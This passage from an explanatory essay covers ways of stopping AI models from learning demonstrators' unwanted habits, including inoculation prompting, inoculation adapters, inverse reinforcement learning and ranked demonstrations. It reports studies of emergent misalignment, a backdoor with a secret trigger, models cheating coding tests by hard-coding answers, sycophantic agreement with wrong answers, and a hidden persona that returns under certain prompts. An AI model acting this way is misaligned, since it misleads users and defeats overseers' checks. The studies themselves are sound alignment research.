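| Speak Spanish | 35 | 4 | 75 | 0 |
| Write in capitals | 0 | 100 | 0 | 96 |

The method kept out the capitals almost perfectly, but its success with the Spanish depended a good deal on the test prompt. It kept the Spanish out about a third of the time with one prompt and three-quarters of the time with the other.

The method can also target part of a dataset. GPT-4.1 trained on an even mixture of Spanish and French answers used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When only the Spanish examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably answered in French. If one demonstrator has a known bad habit, a developer could add an instruction requesting that habit to only that person's examples, as long as the records show who produced each one.

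### Why an expected trait leaves less of a trace

Tan and colleagues suggest that a model changes less in training when it already gives the data a high probability. In behaviour cloning, training raises the score of each demonstrated word in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave it. This factor is 0.99 for a Spanish word with a probability of 1 per cent, but only 0.1 if the instruction has already raised that probability to 90 per cent. The instruction doesn't make the capitals more likely, so the model still learns them.

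Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, turn this idea into a score for each answer $y$ to a request $x$:

$$A(x,y) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x, \text{instruction}) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x, \text{no instruction})$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training, and the score $A$ measures how much the instruction explains the answer's occurrence. Fitting a model to a set of answers is equivalent to giving each answer a reward of $\beta \log(q/\pi_0)$, where $q$ is how often the answer occurs in the data and $\beta$ is the constant from the formula for preference training. If the instruction is present, the denominator becomes the larger probability that the model gives the answer with the instruction, and the reward falls by exactly $\beta A$. Training then has to account only for what the instruction does not explain.

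In an invented example, a model before training answers in Spanish 1 per cent of the time and, independently, in capitals 1 per cent of the time. The instruction raises Spanish to 90 per cent and leaves capitals at 1 per cent. It therefore raises the probability of a Spanish answer in capitals from 0.0001 to 0.009, for a score of $\ln 90 \approx 4.5$, and lowers that of an English answer in capitals from 0.0099 to 0.001, for a score of $-2.3$. The difference between the scores, 6.8, is how far the instruction alone shifts the balance towards Spanish.

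Now suppose training continues until the model, when given the instruction, uses Spanish and capitals 99 per cent of the time each. The change is easiest to follow in odds, where 99 per cent is 99 to 1.

| Trait | Odds with instruction, before training | Odds with instruction, after training | Training multiplies the odds by | Odds without instruction, before training | Odds without instruction, after training |
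|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 9 | 99 | 11 | 1/99 | 1/9 |
| Capitals | 1/99 | 99 | 9,801 | 1/99 | 99 |

If the same multipliers apply when the instruction is removed, the finished model writes in capitals 99 per cent of the time but in Spanish only 10 per cent of the time. Training without the instruction would have multiplied the odds of Spanish by 9,801 as well, and the model would write in Spanish 99 per cent of the time.

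An instruction should work better the more strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. If it made the original model speak Spanish 98 per cent of the time, the finished model would speak Spanish only 2 per cent of the time. If the model ignored the instruction, there would be no protection. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper on the same idea, tested this prediction in four cases. It compared how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour in the original model with how well the instruction worked during training. The correlations were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90.

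A fifth case fits less neatly, because none of the instructions made the original Qwen 2 model cheat on coding problems, yet they still reduced the cheating it learned during fine-tuning. One possible reason is that an instruction can raise a behaviour's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, a score of 6.9, without the behaviour appearing in a modest number of samples.

The calculation also shows that inoculation does little about habits the model had before fine-tuning, because it reduces what fine-tuning adds. It would probably leave in place most of the cognitive biases that come from the pretrained model.

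Other evidence also supports the view that the instruction works by changing which answers the model predicts. Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 to answer in Spanish when its instructions included "You are Bob" and in capitals when they included "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" during this second round protected against the Spanish habit about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, although "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. In a similar experiment with German, the name did not protect a model that had never learned the association.

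### Faults in code, flattery and hidden triggers

Most tests of the method concern faults that AI developers worry about. Fine-tuning a model on code with security holes can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples nearly eliminated this effect in GPT-4.1. But the model still wrote insecure code, a narrower habit that the instruction didn't describe.

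Small differences in wording can matter. In the same experiments, instructions with the word "malicious" almost eliminated the problem, while "You are evil" did much less. Another test used 6,000 examples of insecure code with a secret trigger and 6,000 safe examples without it. An instruction that described malice only in response to "an unusual token" protected the model, even though it didn't identify the trigger. An instruction that mentioned only malice was much less effective. Inoculation also blocked the subliminal transfer of a love of owls, which had raised "owl" from about 10 to 25 per cent of answers about a favourite animal. An instruction to hate owls worked too, but one to love birds did not, so the word seems to matter more than the meaning here.

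Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 on programs that passed the one test shown in the problem by hard-coding its answer. They tried four instructions that asked for this kind of cheating. With two of them, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before, even though every training example was a cheat. It had presumably learned how to format its code and follow the request.

Their experiment on flattery is closer to the tax expert example. A small model, Gemma 2B, learned from examples in which a user proposed a correct answer to a maths problem and the assistant praised the user before working through it. Because the user was always right, the model also learned to agree with wrong answers. Adding instructions to praise the user during training made the model praise users less afterwards, but mostly did not reduce the false agreement. The instruction "Behave as if the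 above solution is correct" did reduce it, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. A company that asked only for flattery during training might therefore get a chatbot that sounds less flattering but still tells users they are right when they are wrong.

### Supplying the trait inside the model

A prompt is one way to supply a trait during training. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting with methods that act on a model's internal activity or its weights.

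Preventative steering adds a fixed vector $v$ to the model's activity $h$ at one layer, for every word:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

To find $v$, the researchers collect answers with and without the trait, average the model's activity over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. During fine-tuning, the developer adds $v$ to push the model towards the trait, so the weights don't need to change much to produce it. The developer removes $v$ afterwards.

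Concept ablation fine-tuning does the reverse and prevents the model from using the trait's representation while it learns. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent the trait, the method removes that part of the activity:

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$$

Suppose the activity is two numbers, $(3, 2)$, and the first represents flattery. Steering with $\alpha = 5$ changes the activity to $(8, 2)$, while ablation changes it to $(0, 2)$. In a real model, a person or another model has to decide which directions represent flattery by reading text that activates them strongly.

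An inoculation adapter is a set of small added matrices, of the kind that LoRA uses, which give the model the unwanted trait. The method has three steps:

1. Train the adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait, which can come from a different kind of task.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the demonstrations that show both the skill and the trait.
3. Throw away the first adapter and keep the second.

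Two variants add gates that learn how strongly to apply the frozen adapter to each word. In the complementary variant, the gates also turn the second adapter down whenever they turn the frozen one up.

Riché and colleagues tested the methods in nine set-ups with models from five families. The wanted traits included speaking French and citing academic sources, and the unwanted ones included sycophancy, hate speech and poetic style. They scored the wanted trait on a scale where 0 is the original model's level and 1 is the level of a model trained on clean data. For the unwanted trait, 1 is the level after ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed data. The table compares the methods' average scores.

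| Method | What it needs | Unwanted trait | Wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction that brings out the trait | Less suppression than with adapters | About as much as ordinary fine-tuning |
| Preventative steering | Contrasting answers and access to the model's activity | Less suppression than with a plain or gated adapter | More than with a plain adapter |
| Concept ablation | Directions for the trait, and someone to interpret them | Worse overall trade-off than with adapters | Worse overall trade-off than with adapters |
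| Plain adapter | Examples of the trait alone (usually about 5,000) and an extra training run | Strongest suppression | Less than with prompting or steering |
| Gated adapter | The same, plus gates | More suppression than with steering | About the same as with steering |
| Complementary gated adapter | The same, plus more gates | About the same as with steering | About as much as ordinary fine-tuning |

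The differences are uncertain because results varied widely between set-ups and the averages have wide confidence intervals. The comparison also gave prompting and steering an advantage, because in four set-ups the researchers reported the best of three versions of each but never chose among several adapters. Another method, penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on neutral text, did worst overall.

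The effect depends on what the adapter was trained on. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave about the same result as ordinary fine-tuning. A frozen adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted trait somewhat, but it also reduced the wanted one.

### Traits that no instruction can bring out

A model may be unwilling or unable to show a trait on request. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases. In one, they trained a model on French answers written in a letter-shifting cipher, aiming to teach it French without the cipher. The model could not use the cipher when instructed to. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher, but all three kinds of adapter let it learn some French without reliably learning the cipher.

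In the second case, a safety-trained model would not produce hate speech when instructed to, so the instruction did not stop it from learning hate speech from the data, but adapters did. In the third case, a model without instruction tuning followed prompts unreliably, and only the adapters suppressed its sycophancy, though not completely. Preventative steering succeeded in two of the three cases.

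An expert's habits could be hard to bring out for a similar reason. Few models could imitate a particular surgeon's way of holding an instrument from a one-sentence description. An adapter could in principle learn the grip, but training it would require examples that show the habit without the skill.

### Traits that come back

The Spanish calculation assumed that training changes the odds equally with and without the instruction. The model may instead learn to show the trait whenever the prompt resembles the one from training. It is harmless for an inoculated model to answer in Spanish when asked to, but sometimes an innocent prompt also triggers the trait.

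Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary data. After ordinary training, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when asked in a special format from the training data. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In seven of them, the rate fell to 1 per cent or less without a system prompt. But it was close to 100 per cent with the training instruction, and the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised it to as much as 90 per cent in some models. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back. With a different training instruction, only prompts very similar to that instruction did so.

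Adding clean data has the same weakness. In another of their experiments, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful answers. The model gave almost no malicious answers to standard questions, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were malicious when the prompt asked it to format them as a Python string. Testing the model only on standard questions would therefore miss the problem.

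The problem is smaller when the model trains on answers it wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that asked for them. When that instruction was present at test time, 11.6 per cent of the model's answers to other questions were malicious if it had trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6 per cent if it had trained on another model's. Similar prompts, and ones with the opposite meaning, had no such effect on the model trained on its own answers. Qwen3, however, benefited little from training on its own answers. Including written reasoning in another model's answers also reduced the problem but did not remove it.

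This is a problem for learning from people, because their demonstrations never come from the model. Dubiński and colleagues also found that the effect grew as the training answers became less probable under the model. An expert's answers may well be less probable under the model than another model's, though the researchers did not test this.

Inoculation adapters seem to avoid most of the problem, probably because nothing in the finished model's prompt resembles the missing adapter. In three set-ups where inoculation prompting left such triggers, Riché and colleagues found none with the plain adapter. The gated adapter left weak triggers in one set-up, and the complementary version left clear ones in two. An automated search in two of the set-ups also found no new triggers with the plain or gated adapter, though such a search can miss some.

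### Losing part of the skill

Suppressing a habit can also weaken the skill learned with it. In the experiment with GPT-4.1, the instruction to speak Spanish also made the model learn capitals less well. Tan and colleagues could not explain this, and it did not happen with Qwen2.5. Perhaps the model links everything in the training answers, including the parts it should keep, to the unusual instruction.

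Traits that usually occur together are harder to separate. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning specific formatting habits, such as bold text, emojis or tables, targeting one at a time. Most methods reduced the other habits too, because they acted on a general formatting style. Methods based on narrower internal features had fewer side effects but removed less of the target habit. If an expert's flattery and clear explanations both came from a general friendliness towards the reader, removing one might reduce the other.

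### Habits that nobody planted

In most of these experiments, the researchers put the unwanted trait into the data themselves, so they knew what it was and had examples without it for comparison. This makes the results easy to interpret, but human experts' habits are less uniform and may be connected to their skill.

In one of two tests on human-written text, Wichers and colleagues trained a model to reply to posts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to dispute their opinions. They selected 24,000 pairs of posts and replies for being both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five instructions to be rude that they tried during training reduced the finished model's toxicity more than telling it to be polite at the time of use. Those four instructions also made its replies slightly more persuasive, according to another language model. This is quite close to separating a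 human skill from a human habit, but the judging model may have rated replies higher for being polite, and no one measured whether the replies changed people's minds.

The other test used restaurant reviews, filtered so that every review that mentioned ambiance was positive and every other review was negative. A model trained on these reviews did badly when the pattern was reversed, and the best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy. People had written the reviews, but the filter created the misleading pattern.

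Bhalla and colleagues also looked for unplanted habits in Dolci, a widely used open dataset of preferred and rejected answers. In an earlier test, inoculation prompting had reduced all five traits they planted, including cheerfulness and a fondness for goblins. But it gave no consistent improvement when they tried to stop Dolci from making models more willing to answer harmful requests, and they dropped it from that experiment. Subtracting a score for the unwanted trait from the reward worked better. They also targeted four narrow habits, such as flattery about physics, using whichever method worked best for each. All four decreased on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for invented web links.

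All these methods require someone to identify the trait first. Bhalla and colleagues partly address this by comparing a model's internal features on preferred and rejected answers. The differences predicted quite well which broad features would change in training ($R^2 = 0.9$), but worked less well for habits tied to particular kinds of request ($R^2 = 0.58$). A person still has to decide which of these changes are unwanted.

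That decision requires knowledge of the task. If the doctor who gives older patients a lower dose has a hidden reason for it, inoculating a model against the habit would remove part of her skill.

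## Inferring what the demonstrator was trying to achieve

A method could also remove the tax expert's flattery without anyone identifying it as a habit. It could infer what the expert was trying to achieve, such as a correct and clear explanation, and train a chatbot to achieve that in any way that works, rather than to copy the expert's answers. But the records don't state the expert's aim, so the method has to infer it from the same answers that contain the habits.

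### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the reward function is given and the task is to find a policy that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this by inferring a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Apprenticeship learning uses this idea to find a policy that performs about as well as the expert.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For driving, these might include speed, distance from other cars and staying in lane. The features are known but the expert's weights $w$ are not. If $\phi(s)$ lists the features of situation $s$, the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ is

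$$w\cdot\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

where the discount rate $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy with the same feature totals $\mu$ as the expert therefore earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. The algorithm looks for such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin.
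3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and return to step 2 until the margin is small.

Abbeel and Ng show that their algorithm needs only a few rounds to produce a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, although it may never recover the expert's actual reward weights.

Habits that don't affect the features don't affect the result. If a driver always reverses into parking spaces, and no feature records which way the car faces, the learner may park either way. The list of features is therefore the extra information that separates harmless style from skill. But slips do affect the features. If a driver has one near miss per hundred trips, a policy that matches the driver's averages may have them just as often.

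Syed and Schapire (2008), in *A game-theoretic approach to apprenticeship learning*, show that the learner can sometimes do substantially better than the expert. Their method also uses the direction of each feature, such as that more safety is better, so that no weight is negative. It then chooses the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the expert's policy $\pi_E$:

$$\max_\pi \min_w \; w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\big)$$

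Suppose an expert driver scores 0.6 for safety and 0.7 for speed, and another policy scores 0.8 and 0.75. If the expert's weights on safety and speed add up to 1, the other policy's advantage is a weighted average of 0.2 and 0.05, so it is at least 0.05. The learner can choose this policy without knowing the weights.

This corrects any error, including a shared bias, as long as the correction doesn't make another feature worse. It can't correct a driver who is too cautious, because excessive caution looks the same as a high weight on safety. A person has to specify whether more of each feature is better or worse, as with Dawes's random weights. The learner also needs a simulator or some other way to predict the results of a new policy.

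Later methods allow for random error in the demonstrations. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a probabilistic approach for noisy and imperfect data, such as records of real driving. Methods of this kind typically assume that the demonstrator is "noisily rational", which means that better actions are more probable but not certain. In one common version,

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

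where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action $a$, and $\beta$ measures how consistent the demonstrator is. If someone takes one route 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time, the inferred difference in $Q$ is $\ln 9/\beta \approx 2.2/\beta$. A policy that maximises the inferred reward then takes the better route every time.

For a single repeated choice, this has the same effect as sampling at a low temperature. The advantage is that the inferred reward can also apply to new situations. Researchers used over 100,000 miles of GPS records from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh to learn how drivers value different types of road, and these values can be used to plan trips that no driver in the data made. But if most drivers avoid a certain bridge out of habit, the learned reward will penalize the bridge.

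### A simple rule for what is correct

A question can have a huge number of correct answers. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that solutions to a maths problem can vary in method, wording and even spacing and still be correct. A chatbot needs to give only one of these solutions, so it doesn't need to learn how often an expert would give each one.

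Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behaviour cloning assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known set $\Pi$, which has to cover all the habits a demonstrator might have. The number of demonstrations required grows with $\log|\Pi|$. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the rule for which answers are correct belongs to a known set $\mathcal{R}$, and allow the demonstrator to have any habits.

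There can be far fewer possible rules than possible sets of habits. Suppose a rule accepts three answers to each of 100 questions. For each question, a demonstrator might use any one, any two or all three, which makes seven possibilities. That gives $7^{100}$, or about $3\times10^{84}$, possible sets of habits for a single rule, even if everyone chooses evenly among the answers they use.

Maximum-likelihood training, which behaviour cloning uses, can fail under this weaker assumption. In an example based on one of Joshi and colleagues' proofs, a single question has 20 possible answers. Rule A accepts 10 of them, and rule B, the true rule, accepts 11. The demonstrator always gives the only answer that both rules accept. The learner considers two policies, one for each rule, and each policy chooses with equal probability among the answers its rule accepts.

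| | Policy for rule A | Policy for rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers it chooses from | The demonstrated answer and 9 others | The demonstrated answer and 10 others |
| Probability of the demonstrated answer | 1/10 | 1/11 |
| Relative likelihood after 50 demonstrations | 117 | 1 |
| Share of its answers that are correct | 10% | 100% |

Maximum likelihood selects the policy for rule A, which is wrong 90 per cent of the time. More demonstrations make this worse, because each one multiplies the advantage of rule A by 1.1. Lowering the sampling temperature doesn't help, since the policy gives all ten answers the same probability. This happens because both policies describe a demonstrator with no favourite answer, while the real demonstrator strongly favours one.

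A policy that could take any form would learn to repeat the demonstrated answer and would always be right on this question, but it can fail on new ones. Suppose the possible answers are "yes" and "no", the true rule accepts only "yes", and the only other candidate rule accepts both. Every demonstration is then a "yes". A policy that says "yes" to the questions in the training data and "no" to all others fits the demonstrations perfectly, so maximum likelihood doesn't rule it out. The proof shows that maximum likelihood alone doesn't guarantee good answers. A real network would probably generalise to "yes" anyway, so the proof doesn't show that fine-tuning usually fails.

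### Learning without identifying the rule

Joshi and colleagues' own method never tries to decide which rule is true. It looks for answers that are acceptable under many of the rules that still fit. When every demonstration is correct, it works as follows:

1. Give every candidate rule a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the most support, meaning the largest total weight of rules that accept it.
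3. Look at the demonstrated answer, and set the weight of every rule that rejects it to zero.
4. Double the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own.

The learner never finds out whether its answer was correct, so the doubling in step 4 gives more influence to the rules under which that answer would be wrong, in case one of them is true.

This limits the number of mistakes because the total weight can never rise. Suppose the rules that accept only the learner's answer have a total weight of 5, those that accept only the demonstrated answer have 3, those that accept both have 4, and those that accept neither have 2. The weights change to 0, 6, 4 and 0, so the total falls from 14 to 10. The learner chose the answer with the most support, so the rules whose weight is doubled never outweigh the rules whose weight is removed.

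The true rule always accepts the demonstrated answer, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the initial total of $|\mathcal{R}|$. Therefore

$$M \le \log_2|\mathcal{R}|$$

With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it sees. A simpler method that votes among the remaining rules without doubling any weights can make mistakes in proportion to the number of rules.

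To get a policy for new questions, the learner goes through $m$ demonstrations once, saves its policy at each step, and answers each new question with one of the saved policies chosen at random. If the demonstrations are all correct, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learned policy's error rate is at most

$$\frac{16\log_2|\mathcal{R}| + 12\log_2(2/\delta)}{m}$$

With a million rules, about 7,700 demonstrations are enough to guarantee an error rate below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The bound doesn't depend on how many answers are possible or how many are correct, so no amount of harmless variation in style changes it.

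If the demonstrator makes mistakes, the learner reduces the weights of rules that conflict with a demonstration instead of setting them to zero. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the demonstrator's average score and the best possible one. The learner then falls short of the demonstrator by an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}} + \frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}$$

Joshi and colleagues believe that Syed and Schapire's method, which also keeps weights on possible rewards, could be adapted to this problem, but its error would shrink only as $1/\sqrt{m}$, even with a perfect demonstrator.

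The guarantee compares the learner's score with the demonstrator's, not with the best possible score, so it allows the learner to be wrong as often as a biased expert, though not necessarily in the same cases. The method is also far from practical for language models. A network with $N$ 32-bit parameters can represent up to $2^{32N}$ rules, and the simplest version of the method stores a weight for each. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to approximate the method and which set of rules to use.

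### Several answers to one question

The learner needs fewer demonstrations if it can give several answers and the best one counts, even though each training question still has only one demonstrated answer. Joshi and colleagues show that, when demonstrators are always correct, giving $k$ answers reduces the maximum number of mistakes to $\log_{k+1}|\mathcal{R}|$, where a mistake now means that all $k$ answers are wrong. With a million rules and nine answers per question, the learner makes at most six mistakes.

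Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, found a larger benefit when the demonstrator is imperfect. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the demonstrator gives the correct one 52 per cent of the time. A learner that gives one answer has to find out which is more common, and needs about 2,500 demonstrations for the gap of 4 percentage points to reach two standard errors. If the learner may give two answers, it can give both without seeing any demonstrations.

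In harder problems the learner can't list every possible answer, but a second answer still helps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest acceptable shortfall from the demonstrator's score, and $\delta$ the acceptable probability of exceeding that shortfall. In the worst case, the learner needs a number of demonstrations of the following order.

| Answers per question | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|
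| One | $\dfrac{\log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$ |
| $k \ge 2$ | $\dfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\dfrac{\log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert}{\log k} + \log\dfrac{1}{\delta}\right)$ |

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, moving from one answer to two reduces the requirement by a factor of roughly 100, ignoring constants. Further answers help much less, and some of their benefit can disappear if one policy has to do well under every candidate rule.

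Chakraborty and Ma's learner picks its answers one at a time, each time maximizing the total weight of the newly satisfied rules. The rules that only the learner's answers satisfy then weigh at least $k$ times as much as the rules that only the demonstrated answer satisfies. In the simplest case, where answers are either right or wrong, the learner multiplies the weights of the first group by $3/4$ and those of the second by $1 + k/4$, and the total weight cannot rise. No single demonstration eliminates a rule, so one bad demonstration can't rule out the correct rule.

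These results compare the best of the learner's answers with the demonstrator's single answer, so they are useful only if someone can tell which answer is best. A programmer can run tests on five versions of a function, but a patient given five suggested doses has to take one without trying them all first. Chakraborty and Ma do not determine how much worse the results would be if the method of choosing were imperfect.

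### The same behaviour with opposite aims

To correct a stable bias, a learner has to infer both what the expert wants and how the expert's actions fall short of it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot reveal both. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which contains all the person's rationality and biases and turns the reward into a policy for choosing actions, $p(R)$. Observers see only the policy, and many combinations of planner and reward produce the same one.

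Suppose the doctor who gives patients over seventy less of a drug can choose only a full or a reduced dose, and always chooses the reduced dose for these patients. Each of the following combinations predicts her choices perfectly.

| Planner | Reward for the reduced dose | Reward for the full dose | What a learner should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Give the reduced dose |
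| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Give the full dose |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward and always reduces | 0 | 0 | Give either |

The indifferent planner fits any other rewards equally well, including ones that make the doctor's habit harmful.

By Bayes' rule, the data cannot change the relative probabilities of these explanations, because each gives the doctor's behaviour a probability of 1. Watching her treat other kinds of patient wouldn't help, because we can extend each explanation to cover them. For instance, if we reverse every reward, the perverse planner fits any behaviour that the rational planner fits.

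A learner that tries to play safe can still do badly. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1. A learner that always picks the same one of the two doses could lose 2 points per patient, if that dose has a reward of −1 and the other has a reward of 1. Choosing at random reduces the expected loss to 1 point, half of the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, if the reward could be anything, no policy can guarantee a loss below half of the worst possible one.

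It seems natural to prefer the simplest explanation, and a perverse doctor sounds like a strange theory. But this doesn't solve the problem if we measure simplicity in the standard way, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program also determines the policy, because one can run the planner on the reward. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. All three explanations in the table come close to that minimum:

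- The rational one needs the policy, an instruction to give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, and an instruction to choose the highest reward.
- The perverse one needs the same program with two minus signs.
- The indifferent one needs the policy and a reward of zero.

A realistic account of the person would probably be longer, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias, such as how much irrelevant numbers influence what someone will pay for chocolate and why they have less influence with wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on it, because adding two minus signs to the realistic account barely lengthens it. Someone could design a programming language in which the realistic account is very short, but they would already have to know that account. Counting the program's running time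 as well as its length doesn't help either.

The result matters less for a learner that only needs to match the expert. Under all three explanations in the table, giving the reduced dose matches the doctor's own performance exactly. It matters more when the learner is supposed to do something the expert consistently doesn't do, because the learner then needs a reason to treat the expert's choice as a mistake.

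Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can help us infer their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confident play that he is probably ahead. She calls in both cases. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner, but we would still have to know what each part of the procedure represents.

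### Assumptions about the expert's biases

People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what counts as rational, which they cannot have learned from behaviour alone. Researchers have tried to give learners such assumptions.

One approach is to list the likely biases in advance. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead and hyperbolic discounting. In hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward $r$ after a delay of $t$ days is

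$$\frac{r}{1+ct}$$

where $c$ sets how quickly value falls with delay. This can make people reverse their own plans. Suppose $c = 1$, and writing tests for a program costs a programmer 4 units of effort on the day but saves 6 units the day after. A week ahead, the cost is worth $4/8 = 0.5$ and the benefit $6/9 \approx 0.67$, so the programmer plans to write the tests. On the day, the cost is worth 4 and the benefit only $6/2 = 3$, so the programmer skips them.

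A learner that assumes noisy rationality with ordinary discounting cannot explain this reversal. If most of its data show what the programmer does on the day, it will probably infer that tests aren't worth writing. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting can explain both the plan and the action with the same preferences, and can train a policy that writes the tests. It still has to assume that the plan was sincere rather than meant to impress the manager. This approach also works only if its list of biases includes the ones that matter, and psychologists have described hundreds.

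Another approach is to learn the biases, as Shah and colleagues (2019) did by training a network to act as the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two kinds of assumption behind this work. One is that the person's planning is close to noisily rational, so the network starts as a noisily rational planner and adapts to the person's systematic errors. The other is that the reward is known for some examples, so the network can learn the planner from them.

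Known rewards can rule out some explanations for the doctor's doses. Suppose we know that the full dose is best for thirty-year-olds, and she gives it to them. If she uses the same planner for everyone, she isn't perverse. The indifferent planner still fits, because it can include a habit of giving thirty-year-olds full doses. To rule it out, we would have to change her aim, for example by asking her to minimize the cost of treatment, and see whether her prescriptions change.

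A learner can correct a demonstrator's bias if the bias carries over from one task to another. Suppose a doctor gives 10 per cent less than the best dose whenever the best dose is known. If she gives a new patient 90 mg, the learner can infer that she was aiming for 100 mg. This correction would be a mistake if she had a reason for the lower dose that the learner couldn't see.

### Ranked demonstrations

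A person may be able to say which of two demonstrations is better without being able to give a better one. Brown and colleagues (2019) use such rankings to learn a reward function. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward for demonstration $\tau$, they train the function to make the observed rankings probable under

$$P(\tau_2 \text{ ranks above } \tau_1) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_2)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)}+e^{R(\tau_2)}}$$

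A policy then learns by maximising this reward. In video games and simulated robot tasks, such policies often did better than the best demonstration.

The reward can lead a policy to outperform the demonstrations because it reflects what makes one demonstration better than another. Suppose three recordings of a robot arm assembling a part take 90, 70 and 50 seconds, and a person ranks the faster ones higher. A reward that falls as completion time rises fits this ranking. Training a policy on that reward favors finishing in under 50 seconds, whereas imitating a mixture of the three recordings would not.

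A ranking doesn't show why one demonstration is better than another. If the operators who ranked higher were faster but also handled the part more roughly, a reward for rough handling would fit the ranking as well as a reward for speed, and a policy trained on it might break the part. Ranking some demonstrations that are fast and gentle, or slow and rough, would distinguish the two explanations. A personal bias is easier to remove, as long as the demonstrations include better alternatives and the ranker prefers them. If the ranker shares the demonstrators' bias, the learned reward will include it.

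Rankings also avoid much of the problem with opposite rewards, because they show directly which behaviour someone prefers. But the learner now has to assume that the ranker, rather than the demonstrator, is reasonably rational.

### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

No model of a person's biases will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors different models tolerate. A learner that assumes a perfectly rational demonstrator tolerates none. For example, if the demonstrator slips once, this learner has to conclude that the slip was as good as the usual action.

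A learner that assumes noisy rationality tolerates much more. The reward it infers correctly identifies the best actions as long as the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. The exact frequencies don't matter, so someone who chooses the best of three actions 40 per cent of the time, and the others 35 and 25 per cent of the time, satisfies this condition. Sampling at a low temperature depends on essentially the same condition, so a stable bias can make both methods fail. For the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, and not just identify the best, the demonstrator has to fit the noisily rational formula exactly, although the learner doesn't need to know $\beta$.

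The learner also needs the right discount rate. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that however small the error in the rate, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one. In 2022 they had expected a slightly wrong rate to do only slight harm.

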